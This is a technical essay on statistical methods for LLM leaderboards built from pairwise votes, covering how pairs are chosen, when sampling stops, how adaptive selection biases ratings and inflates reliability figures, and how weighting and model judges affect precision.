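In a Bradley–Terry fit, each verdict on a pair adds p(1 − p)/s² to the information about the gap between the two ratings, where p is the true win rate and s is 173.7 points. If only direct comparisons count, the variance of the estimated gap is 1 divided by the total information. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a 90% to 10% pair, or 36% as much, so the uneven pair needs 2.8 times as many verdicts for the same precision. The loss is mild at moderate gaps. A verdict on a pair 100 points apart adds 92% as much information as one on an even pair, falling to 73% at 200 points and 33% at 400.

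Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion Arena*, describe a leaderboard that collects votes from people using ordinary AI apps. They argue for close pairs partly because such pairs have higher entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. An even comparison has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90% to 10% comparison has 0.47 bits. But entropy understates how much information uneven pairs lose, because the error in the ratings depends on p(1 − p).

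Ranking two models does not require a precise estimate of the gap between them. If one model has a 90% chance of winning each comparison, it will win at least six out of ten with a probability of 99.8%. Close pairs should get most of the votes because they give more information per vote and their order is the hardest to settle.

### Close pairs and connected graphs

Comparing each model only with its nearest neighbours gives less precise estimates of the gaps between models far apart in the list. Suppose ten nearly equal models share 9,000 verdicts. In a chain, where each model meets only the next one in the list, each of the nine links gets 1,000 verdicts. The error in the gap between neighbours is 2s/√1000, or 11 points. The gap between the first and last models is the sum of nine gaps with independent errors, so its error is √9 × 11, or 33 points.

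If the organisers spread the same number of verdicts over all 45 pairs, each pair gets 200, which alone would leave an error of 25 points. But any two models are also linked through each of the other eight. An indirect comparison with 200 verdicts on each link is as precise as 100 direct verdicts, because the variances of the two links add. Each pair therefore has the equivalent of 200 + 8 × 100 = 1,000 direct verdicts, which reduces the error to 11 points, even for the two models at opposite ends of the list.

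Many evaluators instead compare every model with one common baseline. With 1,000 verdicts per model, the gap between two of the other models has an error of 15.5 points, because those two are compared only indirectly, through the baseline. If the baseline loses 90% of the time, the error rises to 26 points. Consistent with this, *Arena-Lite* (2024) reports that pairing models directly in a tournament produces more accurate rankings from fewer comparisons than using a common baseline.

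The advantage of comparing all pairs disappears when the models differ widely in strength. The table repeats the example with each model 200 points above the next.

| Errors with 9,000 verdicts | Chain | All 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal models: neighbours | 11 points | 11 points |
| Nearly equal models: top and bottom | 33 points | 11 points |
| 200 points apart: neighbours | 13 points | 20 points or more |
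| 200 points apart: top and bottom | 39 points | 42 points |

When the ratings are widely spaced, the chain gives a better estimate even of the gap between the two ends. They are 1,800 points apart, so the weaker one almost never wins, and comparing them directly provides almost no information.

Most pools lie between these extremes. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models with ratings spread over 1,000 points and compared only models whose ratings differed by no more than a set limit. The total variance of the estimated ratings was high when the limit was very small, fell to a minimum as the limit grew, and then rose again. With 10,000 comparisons, the variance was 37% lower than under random pairing, and with a million it was 32% lower. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes, random pairing would need about 59% more votes to match the 37% reduction. In a related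 simulation, a limit of about 150 points recovered the true ratings best.

Both simulations drew their votes from the Bradley–Terry model. The size of the saving depends on how widely the ratings are spread. If all the models are within 200 points of each other, a vote on any pair gives at least 73% as much information as a vote on an evenly matched pair, so careful pairing can save much less.

### Rules for picking the next pair

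Uniform sampling gives every pair the same chance of being chosen. It needs no ratings, so it can start at once, and it connects the comparison graph quickly. With 50 models, about 170 random comparisons give a 95% chance that a path of comparisons links every model to every other. But it keeps using votes on pairs whose order is already obvious.

Nearest-rating pairing matches models whose current ratings are close. In Wang and colleagues' version, the program first picks a model, favouring those that have a rarely compared neighbour. It then picks an opponent within the distance limit, again favouring pairs with few comparisons. If too few models are in range, it uses the closest ones. The platform paired its first ten or so models at random because there were no ratings yet.

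The same idea works for single items. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had language models compare 229 descriptions of acts, with 1,717 comparisons per run, or about 15 per act. After an initial phase, the scheduler drew up to 500 random candidate pairs at each step and chose the one with the best combination of close ratings, few earlier comparisons and different moral categories. Between 16% and 20% of the comparisons repeated an earlier pair. Scheduling can't do much to make up for so few comparisons. At 15 comparisons per item, even a full fit to a well-connected graph of equal items estimates the gap between two of them with an error of about 127 points.

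Swiss tournaments, common in chess, pair competitors with similar running scores and avoid rematches. This makes raw win rates misleading, because a strong model soon meets only strong opponents and wins about half its games. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, simulated 30 models under six pairing designs, including uniform and Swiss. Plain win rates and average scores fell furthest behind a fitted statistical model in the uneven designs, such as Swiss. Fitted ratings are therefore a better basis for ranking under Swiss or nearest-rating pairing.

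#### Expected information gain

A more general rule calculates how much each possible comparison would reduce the uncertainty in all the ratings together. For a Bradley–Terry fit, the expected gain from one more verdict on a pair is approximately

½ ln(1 + p(1 − p) × v/s²)

where v is the current variance of the gap between the two models. The program picks the pair with the largest value of p(1 − p) × v, which is high when the two models are close in strength and the gap between them is poorly known.

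Suppose an even pair has an error of 20 points and a 90% to 10% pair has an error of 40. The products are 0.25 × 400 = 100 and 0.09 × 1,600 = 144, so the rule picks the lopsided pair. The rule also keeps the graph connected without a separate instruction. If two groups are weakly linked, every gap between them has a large variance, so the rule picks pairs that span the groups until the variance falls.

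The calculation needs the full matrix of variances and covariances, which a program must update after each vote or batch of votes. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* also chooses pairs by variance. It uses a normal approximation to the errors in the ability estimates, and this approximation holds when the votes are sparse.

#### Chatbot Arena's interval-shrinking rule

LMSYS proposed a simpler rule that looks at one pair at a time. It picks pair a with a probability proportional to

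√(Σ_a/n_a) − √(Σ_a/(n_a + 1))

where n_a is the number of votes on the pair so far and Σ_a is the estimated variance for its win rate. The first term is the current standard error, the second is what it would be after one more vote, and the difference is the expected improvement.

The rule mainly evens out the number of votes per pair and only weakly favors close pairs. If we take p(1 − p) as the variance, an even pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as an even pair with 400. With equal numbers of votes, an even pair is only 1.7 times as likely to come up as a 90% to 10% pair, and in the long run it collects only about 1.2 times as many votes.

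### The 54% and the 5%

LMSYS measured the saving by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 real votes, then simulating votes from those scores under random and adaptive sampling.

| What the votes had to estimate | Random | Adaptive | Extra votes for random | Votes saved by adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates of all pairs, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 54% | 35% |
| Bradley–Terry scores, to a precision of 0.3 (52 Elo points) | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% | 5% |

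The saving is much larger for win rates because LMSYS estimated each pair's win rate only from votes on that pair. Random sampling leaves some pairs with hardly any votes, especially early on. With 50 models, 6,800 votes come to fewer than six per pair on average. A Bradley–Terry fit can use votes on other pairs when a pair has few of its own, so evening out the counts helps much less.

Later papers sometimes misreport this result. Katoch and colleagues cite it as "a 54% reduction in required battles", but random sampling needed 54% more votes, which makes the reduction 35%. That figure applies only to the table of win rates. For the scores, which the leaderboard uses to rank models, the saving was 5%.

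These simulations compare only one adaptive rule with random sampling, so they don't show the most that adaptive sampling can save. Wang and colleagues found a larger saving for scores with a rule that concentrates on close pairs, though their pool was built differently.

### Stopping at a stated confidence

The rules so far choose pairs but don't determine when to stop. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) addresses a different task, naming the best k models with as few comparisons as possible and an error probability of at most δ. With k = 1, the task is to find the single best model.

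Naming the wrong set requires at least one swap between a model inside the top k and a model outside it. Goldberger and Rudi call these boundary pairs. With 50 models and k = 5, there are 5 × 45 = 225 of them among the 1,225 pairs, and the order within the top five doesn't matter. Their algorithm starts with equal target shares for all pairs and repeats four steps:

1. Compare the pair whose number of comparisons is furthest behind its target.
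2. Add the verdict, refit the ratings and list the boundary pairs.
3. For each boundary pair, refit the ratings under the condition that the outsider is at least as strong as the insider, and record how far the log-likelihood falls. Stop if even the smallest fall exceeds a threshold.
4. Otherwise, shift the target shares towards the comparisons that would do most to rule out the likeliest swaps.

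The targets always include a small uniform share, which shrinks over time. This share keeps the graph connected and helps the algorithm recover if unlucky early results suggest the wrong top k.

To illustrate the stopping test with two models, suppose δ is 5% and A has won 60 of 100 comparisons against B. Forcing A and B to be equal lowers the log-likelihood by 2.0. The algorithm stops when this drop exceeds a threshold of ln(1/δ), or 3.0, plus terms that grow slowly with the number of comparisons. With its free constant set to 1, the threshold is 5.0 after 100 comparisons, so the algorithm continues. If A keeps winning 60%, it stops after about 275 comparisons in total.

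An ordinary 95% interval would already exclude an even split after 100 comparisons, but that interval is valid only when the number of votes is chosen in advance and the result is checked once. Someone who checks after every vote and stops the first time the interval excludes 50% will name a false winner much more than 5% of the time. The higher threshold accounts for this repeated checking.

Goldberger and Rudi prove that, as δ approaches zero, the expected number of comparisons approaches the theoretical minimum. This result applies to very strict error limits and doesn't guarantee the fewest comparisons at 5%. The theory also requires a real gap between the kth model and the next. If A's true win rate is 51%, the two-model test takes about 40,000 comparisons, and if the models are exactly equal, it may never stop. Organisers therefore need a cap on comparisons and a way to report that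 the top places remain undecided.

Earlier methods work by elimination. Goldberger and Rudi describe one called SEEKS, which picks a model close to kth place and compares the others with it. Models that are clearly better enter the top k, those that are clearly worse drop out, and the procedure repeats with the rest. The number of comparisons a model needs grows roughly with the inverse square of its distance from the top-k boundary, so a model half as far from the boundary needs about four times as many comparisons.

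### Schedules fixed in advance

Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti study how to divide comparisons among the permitted pairs before any results come in, which is useful when organisers can't react to results or can compare only certain pairs. They choose each pair's probability of being compared to maximise the spectral gap, which measures how fast corrections spread through the pool. Finding these probabilities is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

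The researchers tested the optimised schedule on two groups of 20 players. Everyone could meet everyone else in their own group, but only one pair linked the groups. On average, one group was stronger by the equivalent of 174 Elo points. Ratings started equal, K was equivalent to about 17, and the researchers ran each schedule ten times and averaged the ratings over time. The optimised schedule brought the ratings close to the true strengths much faster than a uniform schedule, which gave every permitted pair the same probability. It also did much better when 20 pairs linked the groups, because the uniform schedule still made most comparisons within groups.

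The single-link case can be worked out directly. There are 381 permitted pairs, so the uniform schedule assigns one comparison in 381 to the link. The spectral gap is largest when about a third of comparisons go to the link and the rest go to pairs that include one of the two linked players. The gap is then almost 50 times as large as under the uniform schedule.

For 10,000 comparisons among players of similar strength, a Bradley–Terry fit would have these errors:

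| Gap between | Uniform schedule | Optimised schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary players in the same group | 21 points | 37 points |
| Two ordinary players in opposite groups | 74 points | 38 points |

The optimised schedule halves the worst error but makes comparisons within a group less accurate, so the uniform schedule is better if the organisers only need a ranking within each group.

Each linked player takes part in about two thirds of all the comparisons. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti warn that their method can load a few players this heavily. In most human tournaments nobody could play that many games, but a language model can answer as many prompts as the organisers will pay for. They also designed parallel schedules, which play many games at once in each round. With one link, the parallel schedule needed about as many rounds as the one-at-a-time schedule needed games, and more than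 ten times as many games in total. With 20 links, both schedules needed about the same number of games, and the parallel one finished in far fewer rounds.

### Several objectives at once

A single ranking doesn't show that one model may be better at code and another at creative writing. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, look for the Pareto frontier, which they define as the set of models that no other model beats on all objectives. A model off the frontier is a poor choice on performance grounds, however a user weights the objectives.

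Their algorithm estimates each model's average win rate on each objective by comparing it with randomly drawn opponents. It works in phases, each about twice as precise as the one before. Once the evidence clearly places a model on or off the frontier, the algorithm stops estimating its win rates. The model remains available as an opponent, so that every model's average win rate is still measured against the same set of opponents.

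Shan and colleagues tested the method by drawing votes, with replacement, from three sets of logged Arena comparisons. The sets covered 8 to 35 models and 5 to 9 objectives, and excluded ties. All the methods found the correct frontier in all 100 trials, but those with uniform sampling needed 1.2 to 301 times as many comparisons.

Much of that range comes from differences in how the uniform methods estimated strength. The fairest comparison is with a version that used the same estimates and stopping rule but kept sampling every model until the end, which needed 4 to 16.5 times as many comparisons as the adaptive algorithm. A uniform method with a Bradley–Terry fit needed 1.2 to 18 times as many, although its stopping rule was unproven. The factor of 301 comes from a method based on smoothed raw win rates. In simulations where every model off the frontier was equally hard to rule out, the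 adaptive algorithm saved almost nothing, because there were no easy models to drop early.

For 35 models and five objectives, the guarantee at default settings requires 350 comparisons per model and objective, or about 61,000 in total, before the algorithm can classify anything but the most extreme cases. The real dataset contained 73,135 usable records. An organiser with a few thousand votes would have to accept a weaker guarantee.

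### Matching the rule to the goal

The best division of votes depends on which mistakes matter. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) derived the best division for evaluations in which judges score each model's outputs separately. If model m has weight ω_m in the ranking error and all scores are equally noisy, the best policy samples each model in proportion to √ω_m. Sampling is therefore uniform when every rank counts equally, and proportional to 1/rank when the weight falls as 1/rank². With 20 models, the 1/rank policy gives the leader 28% of the judging effort and the last model 1.4%.

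The result applies only loosely to pairwise votes, because the information in a vote also depends on the opponent. It also ignores the distances between models, so following it means continuing to score a leader that is already far ahead. Zouhar and colleagues propose a second rule for that problem, which is to score the model that would add most to the weighted certainty of the ranking.

For ranking a whole leaderboard from pairwise votes, choosing pairs by expected information gain is a sensible default. Pairing models with the nearest ratings, with some more distant comparisons, is a simpler alternative. If all the models lie within about 200 points, uniform sampling loses little efficiency and is easier to analyse. For choosing a winner or a shortlist, a rule like Goldberger and Rudi's avoids using votes to order the models at the bottom.

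To place one new model in an established ranking, Wang and colleagues use a binary search. They compare the new model with the one in the middle of the ranking a fixed number of times, then continue in the upper or lower half depending on the result. The search ends when the new model wins about half its comparisons or fewer than three models remain. With 64 established models and ten comparisons per round, this takes about 50 comparisons.

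The search gives only a rough starting point. A newcomer that is 70 points stronger than its opponent still loses most of its ten comparisons 17% of the time, which sends the search the wrong way. A rating based only on the last ten comparisons has an error of about 110 points. The search is good at finding suitable opponents for later votes. After 1,000 comparisons with well-measured models of similar strength, the newcomer's rating has an error of about 11 points, compared with 19 if the opponents are all 400 points away.

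Choosing pairs this way is safest when win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that when win rates don't follow the model, an unadjusted fit gives the most frequently compared pairs more influence over the scores.

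## How adaptive pair selection can change the scores

If win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, choosing pairs based on earlier votes doesn't change the ratings that a fit approaches as votes accumulate. Each vote contributes two factors to the probability of the whole record: the chance that the program picked this pair, given the earlier votes, and the chance of this verdict, given the pair. Only the second factor depends on the unknown ratings, so the same record gives the same best-fitting ratings whether the organisers fixed the pairs in advance or chose them as votes came in. The fit only needs enough votes, on pairs that link all the models, to keep reducing the error in every rating gap.

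This result applies to very large numbers of votes. With few votes, adaptive pair selection can bias the ratings even when the rating model is correct.

### Bias in small samples

Suppose a leaderboard gives a new model ten votes against an equally strong opponent, then adds 90 more only if the new model won at least five. In 38% of cases, it wins four or fewer and keeps its low score. In the other 62%, the extra votes pull any lucky start back towards 50%. The observed win rate averages 44.5% across all cases because the rule doesn't correct unlucky starts. Setting the same minimum number of votes for every model in advance would reduce this bias.

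Pairing competitors with similar scores can exaggerate the differences between competitors. Suppose judges choose at random between 20 equally good essays, and after one round the organisers compare winners only with winners and losers only with losers. Every vote between the two groups went to an essay in the winners' group, so the best-fitting gap between the groups is infinite, and later votes within the groups can't correct it. Real schemes mix the groups more, but the votes that link lucky and unlucky essays are still mostly the early ones that separated them.

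### Evidence from school assessment

Schools and examination boards have studied this problem in adaptive comparative judgement. Examiners decide which of two pieces of work is better, and software fits scores to their decisions and selects pieces of similar quality for the next comparison. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a 2009 trial in which 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design portfolios, or about 19 per portfolio. That is closer to the number a single draft of a text might get than to the number a language model gets on a public leaderboard. After four rounds of Swiss pairing, the target gap between the scores of paired portfolios was 0.67 natural units, or 116 Elo points.

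The software reported a reliability statistic called scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the spread in the scores is real:

SSR = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the fitted scores)

In the trial, the scores had a standard deviation of about 3 natural units and a standard error of about 0.67, which gives an SSR of 0.95. But SSR is calculated as if any spread that the standard errors don't account for were a real difference in quality. If adaptive pairing exaggerates the spread, it also raises the reported reliability.

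Adaptive pair selection can greatly inflate reliability estimates. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated adaptive sessions and obtained scale separation reliability (SSR) values above 0.8 even from random data, for which the true reliability is zero.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then tested this with real English essays. An adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, but the figure fell to 0.82 when judges compared every pair in a subset of the essays. A separate non-adaptive study gave 0.70, yet its scores correlated slightly better than the adaptive scores with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for other essays. The adaptive study therefore looked much more reliable without being more valid. The final journal version gives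 0.84 instead of 0.82 and 0.72 instead of 0.70.

Another check is to have two panels judge the same work. If a reliability of 0.95 were correct, the two sets of scores should correlate at about 0.95. Kimbell reports a test on essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification, in which the reliability was 0.95 but the correlation only 0.64. Pair selection may not explain the whole difference, because two panels can also value different qualities. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma) lists raters' disagreement about what counts as better among the other reasons why SSR can be too high.

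The software's developers accepted the criticism. As Kimbell recounts, they simulated sessions with 100 objects and found that the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended pairing objects at least 1.5 natural units (261 Elo points) apart and completing at least 15 rounds of judging before trusting the SSR. At a gap of 1.5 units, the better object wins about 82% of the time, and each verdict provides 60% as much information as one on an evenly matched pair. With consistent judges, adaptive pairing still reached high true reliability about ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

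Bramley thought the new settings sensible but asked whether adaptivity was worth the trouble, since random pairs give a dependable result with somewhat more judging. The answer depends on which rule selects the pairs. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) reports that uniform sampling sometimes outperformed more adaptive rules in synthetic tests of language-model evaluation.

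A penalty on extreme ratings doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that adaptive and Swiss schedules can greatly increase the bias in fitted strengths, and that current penalties don't account for how these schedules create it. The bias may also change the order of the items. Anyone who ranks twenty drafts with twenty adaptive verdicts each should compare a few of the drafts in all possible pairs, or collect a second set of votes, before trusting the gaps between ratings.

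### Checking until the result looks clear

Checking ordinary 95% intervals repeatedly can produce many false claims. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and examined their ranks 200 times as results came in. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs.

Goldberger and Rudi's stopping rule accounts for repeated checking, but only for the question of which models belong in the top k. A more general method measures the evidence that model A is better than model B by the winnings of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one unit and, before each vote between A and B, bets a fifth of their current wealth on A. Their wealth grows by 20% if A wins and shrinks by 20% if A loses. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches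 20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator can therefore check after every vote and declare A better once the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false declaration.

Statisticians call such a process an e-process and the resulting guarantee "anytime-valid". The guarantee holds under adaptive sampling because the program can choose a pair for any reason, as long as it chooses before it receives the vote.

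If A wins 60 of the first 100 votes, the wealth is 1.2^60 × 0.8^40 = 7.5, which is below 20, so the evaluator continues. At the same win rate, the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 votes. Staking a fifth of the wealth on each vote is best if the true win rate is 60%. Nobody knows that rate beforehand, so Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%.

A leaderboard makes many such comparisons at once, so each one needs a stricter threshold. With M models, there are M(M − 1) statements that "i is better than j". The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% equally among them, which raises the threshold to M(M − 1)/0.05. For ten models, the threshold is 1,800, which a model with a 60% win rate reaches after about 370 votes on the pair. For fifty models, it is 49,000, which takes about 540 votes. The number of statements is 27 times larger, but the number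 of votes rises by less than half because wealth grows exponentially with votes.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to pairwise votes. Its method, SERPANT, builds an e-process for each pair, picks comparisons through a kind of tournament and can stop early once the evidence is strong enough. Khosravi and Huo's method covers benchmarks where every model answers the same questions and doesn't apply to pairwise votes.

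The guarantee often reduces statistical power only slightly. With a single planned look at the data halfway through, Khosravi and Huo's method certified about as many differences as the strongest ordinary method. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), an anytime-valid test left five of nine neighbouring pairs of models undecided, while an ordinary test left four.

A method of this kind may also leave parts of a ranking undecided. *AnyRank* (2026) ranked 15 robot-control programs, some with few trials. A Bradley–Terry fit with a tie parameter gave a complete order and placed some of the little-tested programs high. *AnyRank* left many pairs unranked because the evidence didn't show which program was better. In a test with ten programs, it settled all 45 pairs in 3,259 trials, while a method using the simple correction needed 5,191.

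### When the pairing decides the order

If real win rates don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of pairs can change the ranking permanently. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry ratings can match all three win rates, so the fitted ratings depend on how many votes each pair gets.

Let x be A's rating when B's is 0. By symmetry, C's rating is −x. If the A–C pair gets w times as many votes as each of the other pairs, A's expected and actual scores match when

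(0.60 − E(x)) + w × (0.45 − E(2x)) = 0

For small gaps, E(x) is close to ½ + x/695, which gives

x ≈ 695 × (0.1 − 0.05w)/(1 + 2w)

| Votes on A–C, relative to each other pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | +12 | 0 | −12 |
| 2 times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 times | −8 | 0 | +8 |
| 10 times | −13 | 0 | +13 |

A ranks first when all pairs are sampled equally, but C ranks first when A–C gets four times as many votes. Collecting more votes in the same proportions makes the scores more precise without changing which model ranks first. A rule that favours close pairs would tend to oversample A–C, since its 55% win rate is the closest to even. Online Elo has the same problem, because in the long run its ratings also make each model's predicted average score match its actual average against its usual mix of opponents.

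Anytime-valid tests don't remove the difficulty, because with enough votes they would correctly certify that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. According to Khosravi and Huo, Gu and colleagues' method uses transitivity to infer further results from certified ones. If it certified A over B and B over C first, it would rank A above C, even though C wins most of their direct comparisons.

### Inverse-probability weighting

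A leaderboard can stop the sampling rule from changing the target by fixing how much each pair should count. LMSYS chose to give every pair of models equal weight. Inverse-probability weighting then divides each vote by the probability P with which the program picked that pair. With x now standing for the row of +1, −1 and 0 for one vote, the fitted ratings solve

sum over votes of (1/P) × (S − E)x = 0

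The program picks a pair with probability P, and each vote on that pair is weighted by 1/P. On average, every pair then contributes equally. An ordinary fit solves the same equation without this weight. In the example with four times as many A–C votes, the probabilities are 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6, so an A–C vote counts a quarter as much as a vote on another pair. With this weighting, the ratings return to +12, 0 and −12.

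The program has to record the probabilities when it picks the pairs. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reweighted about 89,000 Arena votes using each pair's share of the votes in place of P. This gives all observed pairs equal total weight, but it can't correct for a program that picked a pair more often for some kinds of prompt than for others.

Every pair also needs a nonzero probability of being selected. A program that always picks the pair with the largest expected information gain gives all other pairs a probability of zero, and weighting can't replace the missing votes. The usual solution is to draw a fixed share of pairs at random. Standard confidence intervals also require the selection probabilities to stabilize over time.

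#### What weighting costs

Weighting makes the ratings less precise. For three models of nearly equal strength and 6,000 votes, the errors are:

| Error in the gap | A–C | A–B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| Four times as many A–C votes, no weighting | 5.2 points | 8.2 points |
| Four times as many A–C votes, with weighting | 6.3 points | 8.4 points |

The extra A–C votes make the estimate of the A–C gap more precise only if the votes are unweighted. With weighting, that estimate is no more precise than under equal sampling, and the estimate of the A–B gap is less precise.

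The loss grows when some pairs are very rare. Suppose a program draws 90% of its votes from pairs among the top five of ten models and the other 10% from all 45 pairs. The 35 pairs that include a model outside the top five get about 8% of the votes but, with all pairs weighted equally, carry 78% of the weight. By the usual formula for weighted samples, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), 10,000 such votes are worth only about 1,300 evenly spread votes for estimating the ranking as a whole.

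*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, by Gabriel Sargent and colleagues, tested what happens without weighting. The team used a reward model, a program that scores answers, to simulate votes on ten language models, with ties about as common as in Arena. Each run had 10,000 votes, and all four sampling rules drew 10% of the pairs at random. The table shows how often a nominal 90% interval contained the equal-weight target for the worst of the 45 rating gaps.

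| Sampling rule for the other 90% | Without weighting | With weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Only pairs among the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| Favour pairs with close scores | 50% | 87% |
| Triple weight for models in the top 30% | 72% | 88% |
| LMSYS's interval-shrinking rule | 88% | 88% |

LMSYS's rule did well without weighting because it spreads votes almost evenly across pairs. The other rules made the unweighted intervals much less reliable.

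Adaptive sampling can still help when the evaluator has a narrow question and uses a weighted analysis. To identify the best model, Sargent and colleagues concentrated votes on pairs that included any model that could still be the best. Using weighted analysis, they certified the right winner in 52% of runs, compared with 38% under uniform sampling.

If the Bradley–Terry model fits well, the unweighted fit is better because it is more precise and approaches the same ratings as the weighted fit. A simple check is to fit the votes both with and without weights. If the ratings differ by more than their errors can explain, the order depends on how much weight each pair gets.

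#### Equal weight is also a choice

Weighting keeps the target fixed only while the pool stays the same. Suppose a company adds a close copy of A to the three-model pool. The copy beats B 60% of the time, loses to C 55% of the time and splits its votes evenly with A. If all six pairs have equal weight, A and its copy are rated about +9, C is at 0 and B is at −17. B used to rank above C and still wins 60% of their direct comparisons, but C now ranks higher because the copy tends to beat B and lose to C.

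Equal weight makes a ranking reproducible, but it doesn't make the order correct when the win rates form a cycle. Someone who wants to know whether model B or model C is better should look at the votes between them.

### Combining human votes with a model judge

PP-Rank, a method from Sargent and colleagues, recovers some of the precision lost through weighting by adding a language-model judge, which can predict human votes on many more prompts than people have time to assess. The judge may have systematic biases, so PP-Rank uses the human votes to measure and remove them.

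For the win rate of one pair, the calculation is

estimate = λ × (judge's average on extra prompts) + (human average − λ × judge's average on the same prompts)

Suppose the judge predicts that A will win 70% of the time on 30,000 extra prompts. On the prompts with human votes, it predicts 69%, but people choose A 62% of the time. If λ = 1, the estimate is 70 + (62 − 69) = 63%. This removes the judge's 7-point bias, and the extra prompts average out differences between prompts. PP-Rank applies the same correction to the full Bradley–Terry equation, still dividing each human vote by the probability of selecting its pair.

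The setting λ controls how much weight the judge's predictions get. At zero, only human votes count. The method estimates the value of λ that gives the smallest variance, so with enough data, a poor judge shouldn't make the ratings less precise on average than human votes alone would.

In tests on ten models, PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 30% to 36% compared with weighted human votes alone. It recovered the exact order in 36% of runs, up from 29%, and certified the right winner in 74%, up from 52%. These gains may be smaller with real voters, because the simulated voters, except in ties, always preferred the answer that the reward model scored higher.

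Using the judge's predictions alone was much worse. None of the intervals for the worst gap contained the target value under any of the four sampling rules. The extra prompts made the estimates precise, but there were no human votes to correct the judge's bias.

#### Why some random sampling must continue

People give different verdicts on the same answers, so no judge can predict every vote. If one could, it could replace human votes, and the sampling rule would no longer matter. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of picking a pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can have an error that shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of votes. The estimate may still improve, but more slowly. An evaluator who needs every pair's win rate must therefore keep collecting some human votes on all of them.

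A good judge reduces how many of those votes are necessary. Let m be the minimum probability of each pair, and let ρ be the probability under a rule that prefers cheap comparisons. The program then picks each pair with probability

m + (1 − number of pairs × m) × ρ

PP-Rank estimates how far m can fall before the ratings become less precise than ratings from human votes alone. It tests this in a fully synthetic simulation of four models, priced at $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens. Each run has 5,000 human votes and 50,000 extra prompts for the judge.

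| Judge's correlation with true preference rates | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0.00 | 0.2% |

The 53% saving requires a judge that predicts the true preference rate exactly for every prompt. With a correlation of 0.71, the saving is about a quarter as large. The saving also depends on the wide range of prices, because most of it comes from using the $40 model less often. The calculation includes only the cost of the comparisons shown to people. Using a real judge would also require the models' answers to the extra prompts, which cost money unless they already exist.

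PP-Rank's guarantees apply when the evaluation time is fixed in advance. An evaluator who keeps checking the ranking and stops when it looks clear needs an additional correction.

### When noisy ratings choose the opponents

Online Elo with nearest-rating pairing matches models by their current ratings, which always contain random errors. Suppose the true strengths in a large pool have a mean of 1000 and a standard deviation of 100 points. At K = 32, the random errors in the ratings have a standard deviation of about 53 points. A model rated 1150 is then probably overrated, and its true strength is on average about 1000 + 150 × 100²/(100² + 53²), or 1117.

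If a model's rating and true strength are both 1150 and it meets only opponents rated 1150, the ratings imply that it should win half its comparisons. Instead, it wins about 55% and gains an average of 1.5 points per comparison. Weak models lose points in the same way, because opponents with similarly low ratings are usually stronger than their ratings suggest. The ratings therefore spread out too far. With random opponents, the errors in the opponents' ratings average about zero, so this drift disappears. At K = 4, the effect is much weaker because opponents rated 1150 are overrated by only about 5 points.

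The clearest evidence is from learning software that uses Elo to match pupils with exercises, counting a correct answer as a win for the pupil. In *Keeping Elo alive*, Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis (2025) simulated 1,000 pupils and 200 exercises with fixed true strengths. Each pupil answered 1,000 exercises, and they repeated the simulation 500 times. The main runs used a K equivalent to 52 on the chess scale. They picked exercises either at random or by current ratings, and either updated the exercises' ratings or held them at their true values.

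| | Exercise ratings fixed | Exercise ratings updated |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Ratings settled | Ratings settled |
| Adaptive selection | Ratings settled | Ratings kept spreading |

When exercise ratings were fixed, adaptive selection did no lasting harm to the spread of ratings, because the fixed ratings anchored the scale. When pupil and exercise ratings could both change, strong pupils mostly met overrated exercises and weak pupils mostly met underrated ones, and the errors reinforced each other. The spread grew faster with a larger K, and fastest when the software aimed for a 50% success rate. When the team chose exercises by their true difficulty instead of their ratings, the ratings stopped spreading.

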